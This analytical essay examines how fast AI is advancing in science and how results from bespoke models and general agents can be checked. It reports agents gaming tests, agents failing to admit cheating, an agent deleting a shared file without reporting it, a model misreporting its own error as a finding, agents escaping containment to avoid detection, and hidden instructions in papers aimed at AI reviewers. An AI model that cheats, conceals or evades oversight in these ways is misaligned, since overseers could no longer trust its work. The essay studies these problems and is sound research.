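METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how fast general models are improving. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it first estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which one can write as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

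Here *t* is the human time for a task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is eight hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on two-hour tasks and a 20% chance on 32-hour ones. The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

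Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continued for a year, the 27-hour horizon would grow about tenfold, to around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

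The extrapolation assumes that the tasks a forecaster cares about resemble METR's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that relied more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. METR's main tasks also take place on a computer, where an agent can try something and see the result at once. A forecast for biology would also need an assumption about how quickly laboratories can run experiments, which the time horizon does not measure.

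The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time people need rises from two to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. A tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore a bigger achievement than one from three minutes to 30.

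AI agents seem to do worse on real work inside AI companies than on the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses company data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His central estimate for OpenAI's real tasks is about 12 minutes. An extrapolation from METR's data gave nearly 27 hours for the best models in September 2026, which is 133 times as long. The gap shrinks to 33 times when he compares the same models. He also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, which would make agents look worse than they are. Even a much smaller gap would matter to anyone who wanted to leave an agent unsupervised.

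### Automating AI research

OpenAI's own figures show that its agents' performance varies widely by task. According to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), in October its agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). A computer can test such code fairly easily, so easy testing doesn't guarantee success. The agents may fail because the code has to fit into a large existing system that they don't fully understand.

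In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, under human supervision, by March 2028. People at the company still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed.

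The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a more demanding milestone even sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The group defines this roughly as when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It moved its forecast earlier after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

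Both forecasts are about AI research, whose experiments run on computers. An agent can write the code for a new training method, run it and measure the result, and more computing power allows more experiments. In this respect AI research is more like mathematics than biology, though large training runs are slow and expensive. An automated AI researcher could help other sciences by building better models, but it would not by itself show that AI can do a biologist's experimental work.

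Epoch AI has tested models on its own research, where people have to judge the quality of the result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that the organisation applies to its employees. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A program that checked only whether the experiment had finished and produced numbers would have missed the mistake.

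A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, well above its predecessor's October score, though the tasks and marking may have differed. The lack of passes is slightly less discouraging because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do on its first attempt.

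### Tom Brown and Harry Collins

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a bolder forecast at a meeting in North Carolina in 2026. Axios reports that he described many aspects of science as "a combination of engineering plus mathematics" and expected that within 12 months models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists for key scientific fields". If he meant mathematics and fields that can test ideas on a computer, recent results make this plausible. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis three months after Anthropic said it didn't expect the methods behind its August result to lead there.

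For experimental fields, Brown's forecast also requires either that laboratories get much faster within the year or that models choose experiments so well that they need far fewer. The second is conceivable, since a great experimental scientist gets more from each experiment than an ordinary one, but none of the eight cases tests it.

The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that language models can do frontier science at all. *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* starts with BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found the laws in data that already fitted them, whereas Kepler had to work out which observations mattered and what would count as a result. Collins accepts that computers can make real discoveries in what he calls a closed space, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed, as in mathematics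 and protein folding. He calls molecular biology "hypernormal" science, because its researchers already agree on what the basic entities are and how they relate, and mostly lack the resources to explore them all.

Collins thinks other science is different because researchers have to agree as a community on what they are looking at, and they invent new language when they meet unforeseen problems. People learn a specialist language by spending time in the group that uses it. A language model learns from the text such groups write, so it can imitate a member very well until the group needs words that don't exist yet. Collins therefore assumes that the hardest checks in science are agreements among people about what counts as evidence, rather than procedures.

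No experiment could settle whether ART counts as a discovery, which partly supports Collins. But the agent noticed the repeats unprompted, and that is a small step towards deciding what is worth attention. Collins could reply that molecular biology is hypernormal anyway. That reply shows a weakness in his argument, because one can nearly always describe a field as closed once a machine has succeeded in it. He also gives little reason to think that agents could never gain membership if they worked beside scientists for months and took part in their discussions.

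Brown and Collins may both be right if the key fields Brown means are mostly closed in Collins's sense. ART could be used to test their disagreement in a field that both would probably accept as science. Agents could try to find out what the system does, choosing the experiments themselves and deciding which results would change their minds. Success would support Brown's view even if people did the laboratory work, but Collins would probably also want to see agents succeed in a field where researchers don't yet agree on the basic entities.

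## How research from each route can be checked

A bespoke model such as AlphaFold produces one kind of output, so an overseer can score it on many cases with known answers. Every new prediction comes from the same fixed network, so the score is a fair guide to new cases that resemble the ones tested. On a case unlike the training data, the model may fail without anyone noticing, because a wrong structure can look as plausible as a right one. AlphaFold 3, for example, wrongly predicted the closed form of the protein cereblon even without a drug attached.

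A general agent chooses its own method, writes its own analysis and describes what it did. It may work differently on the next run, so its past success rate is a less reliable guide to new results than a domain-specific tool's. The overseer has to check both the answer and how the agent reached it. If the agent used a specialist model, that model may also have failed without warning.

### Five checks and their blind spots

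The checks below run roughly from strongest to weakest, judged by how hard it is for a wrong result to pass.

| Check | Cost | Blind spot | Bespoke model | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | From a few hundred dollars of computing to billions of tokens | A formal statement that nobody meant | Rarely applies outside mathematics | Works whatever method the agent used |
| Blind prediction | Cheap to score, but days to years of waiting | Cases unlike those in the test | Measures the model directly | Measures a system that may work differently next time |
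| Replication by experiment | Often weeks or months of laboratory work | Errors that both experiments share | Tests the finding | Tests the finding, but not the agent's account of it |
| Expert review | Hours of a specialist's time | Whatever the report leaves out | Reviewers can learn one method well | Reviewers need the logs and code |
| Review by another AI | Under a dollar to a few dollars | Leniency, and mistakes the two AIs share | Can check the write-up | Can also read logs too long for people |

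Formal proof comes first because checking it doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. A sound proof checker rejects any invalid step, even from an agent that cheats, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

Blind prediction suits domain-specific models best, as CASP and the hurricane seasons show, but mathematicians have also built a blind test for general models. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but never posted online. In its second batch, four AI systems attempted ten problems, and experts refereed the answers. For seven of the problems, at least one system gave a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision. The computing cost was tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. These results are good evidence about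 the systems, but they don't show whether a new proof from one of them is correct.

For a single finding, replication can therefore matter more than a good average score, although it corrects only random errors.

Expert reviewers can judge whether a result is important, which no automatic score measures well, but they often disagree. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, examined reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Given two papers, independent reviewers agreed on the better one 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

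### A protein binder from each route

Suppose a company announces a small protein that binds a receptor on cancer cells and could carry a drug to them.

If the protein came from a bespoke design model, the overseer receives an amino acid sequence, a predicted structure and a score. The overseer first checks how often designs with similar scores have bound in earlier laboratory tests, and whether those tests included receptors like this one. Success can vary enormously between targets, so an overall average isn't enough.

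A laboratory then makes the protein and measures binding at several concentrations. In the simplest case, the share of receptors with a protein attached is

*c* / (*c* + *K*)

where *c* is the protein's concentration and *K*, the dissociation constant, is the concentration that fills half the receptors. If *K* is 10 nanomolar, the protein fills 50% of receptors at 10 nanomolar and about 91% at 100. If *K* is 1,000, it fills only 1% and 9%. A set of measurements that follows this curve is harder to get by accident than a single positive result. The laboratory should also test an unrelated receptor, in case the protein sticks to everything.

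If an agent produced the same sequence, it arrives with a written report. The agent may have chosen the design software, ranked the candidates, picked which ones to send to the laboratory, fitted the curves and written the conclusion. The overseer needs all the checks above and several more:

- the full list of designs, including those that failed
- the rule for counting a design as a binder, fixed before the results came in
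- the raw measurements, so that someone else can fit the curves again
- the logs and code, to see whether the agent dropped data or changed a test

The list of failed designs matters most for checking a result. Suppose a laboratory test wrongly passes 2% of proteins that don't bind, and the agent submits 60 designs, none of which bind. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. If the report described only that design, it would look like a real success. If a laboratory makes the protein again and repeats the test, a protein that doesn't bind has only a 2% chance of passing again, provided the first error was random.

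The overseer should also ask which program's score was used to choose the design. If the agent picked it for its high ESMFold2 score, that score is not further evidence that the design binds. A person using a bespoke model could also hide failures or reuse a score, but an agent can do so without the knowledge of the scientist who signs the report.

### How often agents cheat

An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it passes a test without doing the job the test was meant to measure. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes results for 20 models on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was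 still using and didn't report the deletion.

In Gray Swan's scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The choice of model therefore greatly affects how much checking an overseer needs to do. Even the lowest rate matters in a long project, because if each run carried an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs would be about 55%. The scenarios aren't research projects, so the rate in a laboratory could be higher or lower.

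Asking an AI agent whether it followed the rules is not a reliable way to check its work. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and counted an action as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated without being prompted to, and that most would not admit it when asked. The Institute used a language model to monitor each agent's reasoning and actions for cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

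Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. These results are relevant to large teams of agents like the one OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. Lean can catch a false proof from such a team, but there is no equivalent check for a team that analyses laboratory data.

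Logs and code make bad practice easier to find. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source systems that carry out whole machine-learning projects. Both systems favoured experiments that had scored well on the test data, even when those experiments had weak results elsewhere, which makes a method look better than it is. An AI auditor given only the final paper identified this and other faults with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code as well, its accuracy rose to 74%.

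Luo and colleagues want journals to require both. That seems right, but nobody could read all the logs of a search as long as the one that found the ART enzyme system, so another AI would have to do most of the reading.

### Sound analyses with opposite conclusions

An agent can also mislead without cheating or making an obvious mistake. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents four disputed questions, such as whether coffee is good for health and whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Agents working on the same question had the same data and instructions, except for a short paragraph that gave each one a prior belief. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

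Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite or clearly different results. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection to attitudes.

Reviewers rarely noticed a problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 analyses, or 86%. Panels of human experts approved, by majority, 31 of a sample of 40, or 78%. Both kinds of reviewer saw a summary of the chosen analysis, but not the 99 models the agent had tried and left out. Bespoke models leave less room for this kind of selection because their designers fix the method before anyone asks the question, though people can still choose which predictions to publish.

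Miao and colleagues propose a check called the *m*-value. They have agents produce many reasonable analyses of the same data, then calculate the share whose results are at least as extreme as the published one. If 3 out of 100 are, the *m*-value is 0.03. In the immigration study with human researchers, 13.5% of the reported analyses were among the most extreme 5%, nearly three times the share expected if researchers had picked reasonable analyses at random. Reviewers can use a low *m*-value to decide what to examine more closely, but it doesn't prove an analysis wrong, since an unusual method is sometimes the best one.

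One agent's analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that price, 100 analyses would cost $168, so a researcher could easily run many to find a convenient result, and a reviewer could just as easily run many to check for one. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) makes both points.

### AI as a reviewer of papers

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave every paper that reached full review for its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the AI system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for under $1 each. The system could run code and search the web, and it критiqued its own draft before finishing.

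In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. But respondents thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and dwelt more on minor issues. Among reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would struggle to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

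A test with known errors is more informative than a survey. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, then gave the papers to AI reviewers. The errors ranged from a changed sign in a small term to a citation that reversed what the cited paper had found. The table shows, for several systems, the share of errors each found in the astrophysics papers.

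| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code with detailed instructions | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence request | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 11.9% |

Tools helped where a model couldn't do the check from memory. Claude Code caught most of the numerical errors by writing and running short programs, and Skepthical did best on citation errors because it had to fetch and read the cited papers. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%. The test used only planted errors that someone could locate and check, and the best reviewer still missed more than a quarter of them. It didn't cover whether a paper is new or important, which is harder to judge.

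Two small models trained to review papers found less than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained for. In this case, specialised training could not replace a strong general model.

People can also abuse AI reviewing. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites papers at a 2025 conference that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give favourable scores. It also reports that a detection company flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews for another conference, ICLR 2026, as entirely AI-generated. If a reviewer secretly has an AI write the review, an editor may mistake the AI's opinion for an expert's.

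### AI judgement of research ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues studied how scientists judge which ideas deserve an experiment, a different task from finding an error in a paper. For 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, they invited the authors to judge AI-generated hypotheses. They took the scientific puzzle from each paper, removed the original hypotheses and asked 26 language models to propose new ones. Each author then rated five of these on how novel, feasible and likely to be true they were, and on how willing the author was to pursue them. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

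A null hypothesis predicts that an effect is absent, for example that a drug makes no difference. Scientists proposed one as their main expectation in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models suggested one.

Bao and colleagues had three AI models rate hypotheses using the same instructions and nine-point scale as scientists. The models placed most hypotheses in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ones low scores. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped.

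Two of the judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average score of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, and the corresponding averages from Gemini 2.5 Flash were 6.67 and 4.36. This may reflect leniency towards weak work rather than favouritism towards AI. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a study of AI reviewers that traced a similar preference for AI-written papers mostly to such leniency.

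A small model did better after training on the scientists' ratings. In 69% of pairs of biology hypotheses, it picked the one that a scientist considered more novel. The specially trained reviewers, by contrast, missed almost every planted error. The difference may be because a general model can find an error by reasoning, but has to learn what experts value from examples of their choices.

The study has two important limits. The judges were models from 2025, well behind those of late 2026, and the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their ratings. The study still gives a reason for caution about using AI to rank a laboratory's backlog of untested ideas, because a model that rates nearly every idea favorably doesn't shorten the list.

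### More proofs than readers

In mathematics, the backlog consists of finished proofs. Tao predicts a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", in which AI produces proofs faster than people can verify, explain and absorb them. Journals, prizes and hiring all developed when proofs were scarce. He expects problems at each stage after a proof is produced, including the slow work of turning a first proof into the version that textbooks teach.

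In a post after the release of GPT-5.5, the mathematician Terence Tao counted nearly twenty claimed solutions awaiting assessment on a website for Erdős problems, up from one or two at a time previously. By August the site had dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many had no expert volunteer to check them, and some submitters said they weren't qualified to do so themselves.

OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 manuscripts. If refereeing each one took 20 hours, one specialist would need about seven years of full-time work to referee them all.

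Reviewers can read less, ask more of authors, or both. Tao thinks journals could use AI to screen out papers with poor verification, missing credit or incoherent writing, but that they will still need human referees. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in 2026, asks authors to disclose the tools they used and to supply formal proofs where feasible. Tao would also give more credit for refereeing and explanation and less for being first.

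His strictest proposal is that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a computer has verified the proof. This would limit submissions to what people can explain and address the complaint that AI proofs teach mathematicians little. But it could delay useful results. In November, members of the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis before a readable version existed. A public register of verified but unexplained theorems would let mathematicians use such results at once without treating them as finished papers.

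Better writing by AI won't necessarily help referees either. Tao points out that people tend to take extra care over the steps they found hard, which shows a reader where to concentrate. In a very polished AI proof, the hard and easy steps can look alike.

### Using general models to make checking cheaper

The models that produce the extra work can also help check it. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), about AI-assisted proofs in one branch of mathematics, describes verification as a main bottleneck and suggests using Lean to address it. General models have already made formalising proofs in Lean much faster, as the 11-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. AI-assisted checks have also found faults in human work, including the forty-year-old gap in the classification of finite simple groups.

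Epoch AI's work on Erdős problems shows what a well-documented result can look like. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that solutions to these problems are hard to verify. For some of Epoch AI's own successful attempts, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) therefore links to both a Lean proof and a transcript of the model's reasoning and code. Outsiders can use the proof to check the result and the transcript to check the process. The collection has 68 problems, all of which were unsolved in August. People or AI systems had solved 17 of them by late October.

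AI can speed up checking only where a computer can do most of it. In the binder example, a second AI could, within minutes, refit the curves, search the logs for missing designs and look for altered tests. It should preferably come from a different company, so that it is less likely to share the first one's tendencies. A laboratory would still have to make the protein and test whether it binds.

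## Whether specialised tools are the safer route

A specialised model is easier to check than a general agent, and some researchers think it is also safer to build. They fear losing control of AI systems that are highly capable, work in every subject and act on their own. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Yoshua Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

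These researchers argue that society could have most of AI's scientific benefits from tools that answer questions or perform bounded tasks. The argument has three premises: narrow systems can't pursue broad aims, people can limit how those systems are used, and the systems are good enough to deliver the benefits people want.

### Four versions of the argument

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of superintelligent AI. In his definition, both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains the result to a person. His example of a tool, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but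 leaves the driving to the user.

*Tools versus agents* imagines an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A tool would list both, and a person could reject the first. But the danger may be less obvious, and Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool's summary might leave out a downside that matters to people.

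In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a large collection of AI services in place of a single mind. One service might translate, another might design machine parts, and others would develop new services. Together they could perform almost any task at a superhuman level, while people set the goals. Drexler limits each service's task but not its knowledge, since a translation service can use broad knowledge of the world and still only translate.

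In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre is most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The chapter *Engineering the future* uses "Tool AI" for controllable systems that lack at least one of these. AlphaGo, for example, was superhuman but could only play Go. Aguirre would allow carefully managed systems with two of the three properties, and prohibit those with all three unless someone could make them controllable.

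*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also names three ingredients of dangerous agency: intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and whose actions would be limited to reporting probabilities. Unlike AlphaFold, this system would have general knowledge.

One part of Scientist AI would propose theories to explain the data, and another would average their predictions. Theories that fitted the data well and were short to state would get more weight. If two theories are equally good, and one gives an action a 20% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none, Scientist AI should report 10%. An ordinary network might settle on the second theory and report no risk.

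### Whether a predictor could acquire goals

The first premise is convincing for a system like DeepMind's hurricane model, which outputs numbers describing the weather and was never rewarded in training for what people did with a forecast. It is less clearly true of narrow systems that can act. Bengio and colleagues think such systems might be safe to operate if their abilities are limited enough, but warn that several could collude.

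It is harder to be confident that a broad predictor is safe. Branwen argues that a very intelligent tool would need to search and plan internally, and might find harmful strategies in the process. He was struck by how well GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, could imitate agents.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose two design rules. The first is that training data should distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system treats human goals as facts to explain rather than goals to adopt. The second is that training should never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

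A guardrail would then withhold any answer whose release would raise the estimated log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by more than a set limit. For example, if releasing an answer raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, and a guardrail with a limit of 1 would withhold it.

The same predictor also estimates the harm, so a dangerous predictor would have to understate it consistently. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce such a predictor. In a simplified example, suppose a harmful scheme needs 20 understated answers, and a tenth of possible predictors would understate each one. If the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰ would make all 20. But a single flaw could cause all 20 errors, so the result depends on the assumption that training doesn't favour such flaws.

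The paper also sets out requirements for processing the training data but gives no finished method. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, notes that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. For now, Scientist AI is a research programme with a careful theoretical argument, and AlphaFold is much better evidence that a useful system can work without goals.

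### Branwen's case that tools become agents

Branwen's main objection is that agents outperform tools, so people will keep turning tools into agents. The agents' first advantage is speed. If a person takes up a share *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading system that spends half its time waiting for human approval can at most double its speed by accelerating the other steps.

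The pressure to remove human approval is weaker in experimental science. If an experiment takes ten weeks and a scientist takes two days to approve it, skipping the approval saves less than 3% of the time. In mathematics and AI research, where a computer can test an idea within minutes, waiting for human approval would slow the work much more.

People may also stop being useful for checking AI output. Branwen cites chess tournaments in which people played with the help of programs. At first, the people chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes, some as simple as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games.

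Branwen's second reason is that agents can learn better because they choose what to learn from. Suppose a biologist has 100 measurements to divide between two drugs, and the standard deviation of responses is 10 for the first drug and 2 for the second. Splitting the measurements evenly gives the estimated difference in mean response a variance of 10²/50 + 2²/50 = 2.08. Giving 83 measurements to the first drug and 17 to the second reduces this to 1.44. An even split would need about 144 measurements to do as well.

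But a tool could recommend the 83–17 split and leave the biologist to carry it out. Bengio and colleagues argue similarly in their 2025 proposal that probabilistic predictions can guide experiments without an agent trained by reinforcement learning. So Branwen's example shows the value of choosing data well, which doesn't always require a system that acts alone.

Branwen also argues that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The argument assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it concerns performance rather than safety. An agent that is better on average may still be a worse choice if it sometimes cheats, as every model did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

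Branwen's view has been a better forecast than Karnofsky's. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* cites Karnofsky's claim that a tool should be "our default picture" of how general AI would work. But the leading general models of 2026 work as agents, partly because customers want them to, as *Aren’t AIs just tools?* points out. Even LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it is researching agentic extensions of Scientist AI.

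However, the strongest protein and hurricane models are still tools. They didn't need to act to learn, because people had already collected the data and chosen the question. Branwen's argument seems strongest for open-ended work and weakest where a good dataset already exists.

### Misuse without autonomy

The second premise, that people can keep the use of tools within bounds, has a different problem, which is that a model with no goals of its own can still help someone who has harmful ones. A model that helps design useful proteins or viruses for medicine might also help someone design dangerous ones.

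Developers of biological models have responded mainly by leaving some data out of training. The training data for Evo 2, an openly released DNA model, covers organisms from across the living world but excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. EvolutionaryScale also removed some virus and toxin data before training the open version of its protein model, ESM3.

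These exclusions also make the models less useful for legitimate research on the same viruses, such as vaccine design. Anyone with a copy of an open model can also train it further, which researchers have found can restore some of the missing ability. Developers can instead keep a model on their own servers and vet its users, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind. Companies that make DNA to order can provide a separate check by screening requests.

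A specialised model is in one respect harder to protect against misuse than a general one. A chatbot can refuse a request if it recognises a harmful purpose, though determined users sometimes get around this. A model that reads only DNA letters has no information about why someone wants a sequence. But a specialised model usually requires a skilled user, which limits who can misuse it. General agents weaken this protection because they can run specialist software for people who couldn't run it themselves.

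Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 proposal that Scientist AI could be misused too, for example to help design weapons or propaganda. A user could also repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, then have ordinary software carry out each answer. The combined system would then act as if it had goals, even though the predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers, and they say that technical measures also need to be backed by laws and international agreements.

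So the second premise is true only with controls on access, and it is weakest for models that anyone can download. Drexler and Aguirre both accept that tools could empower people who intend harm. They argue that tools reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and misuse needs separate safeguards.

### What society would give up

The third premise is that specialised tools are good enough. The mathematical results of 2026 count against it. General models disproved the Jacobian conjecture, settled the matrix multiplication exponent, showed that Navier–Stokes flows can break down and, with expert guidance, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Specialised provers might eventually have produced these results, but there is little sign that they were close.

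Defenders of specialised tools can reply that these proofs have had little practical effect so far. The new matrix method is too slow to use on any real computer, and the Navier–Stokes result doesn't change how engineers model fluids. AI's largest gains in medical research and forecasting have come from specialised systems, above all AlphaFold and the weather models. The argument is stronger for forecasting, because better hurricane forecasts help people directly, while AlphaFold's benefit to patients still depends on years of further research.

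A prover that outputs only Lean code would also be a good example of Tool AI, because its output is easy to check and it needs no access to the outside world. Society could keep some of AI's mathematical benefits this way, probably at a slower pace.

Past gains may also understate what society would lose without general models. These models now make specialist models faster and search data that people have no time to read, and nobody knows how much they will contribute to medicine. Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer without highly general, autonomous AI and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks waiting is better than rushing, because almost everyone would still receive the benefits later.

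"Almost everyone" seems too generous. About 60 million people die each year, so around 600 million would die during a ten-year delay. If faster AI could have saved a tenth of them, the delay would lead to 60 million deaths, or about 0.7% of the people now alive. On this crude count, which leaves out future generations, waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Much of the disagreement about waiting is therefore about how likely extinction is and whether a delay would prevent it.

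### Where a rule would draw the line

A policy that favoured specialised tools would need to define which systems count, and a developer's label isn't enough to decide that. GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI sells for the life sciences, is about as capable in other fields as the general model it came from. RumiFold began as a chat model and now predicts protein structures.

General models can build specialised ones, which makes the two even harder to separate. If a general agent writes and trains a new weather model, the result may be as narrow as DeepMind's, but producing it required the kind of system the rule was meant to avoid. If the rule covered only the finished product, general agents would remain at work inside AI companies. If it covered everything used to make the product, it might ban a safe weather model because a general agent wrote the code.

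Combining tools creates a similar difficulty. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's later summary of his model, treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. A regulator who tested each service separately could approve all of them and miss what they can do together.

| What a rule must define | Possible measure | A case that causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
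| Narrowness | Scores on tasks outside the system's stated field | A narrow tool that a general agent can call |
| Autonomy | What it may do, and for how long, without approval | A passive predictor that a user's software queries in a loop |
| Potential for misuse | Controlled tests of how much it helps a user cause harm | A small genomic model with no autonomy |
| Scale | Computation used to train and run it | General models that need less computation each year |

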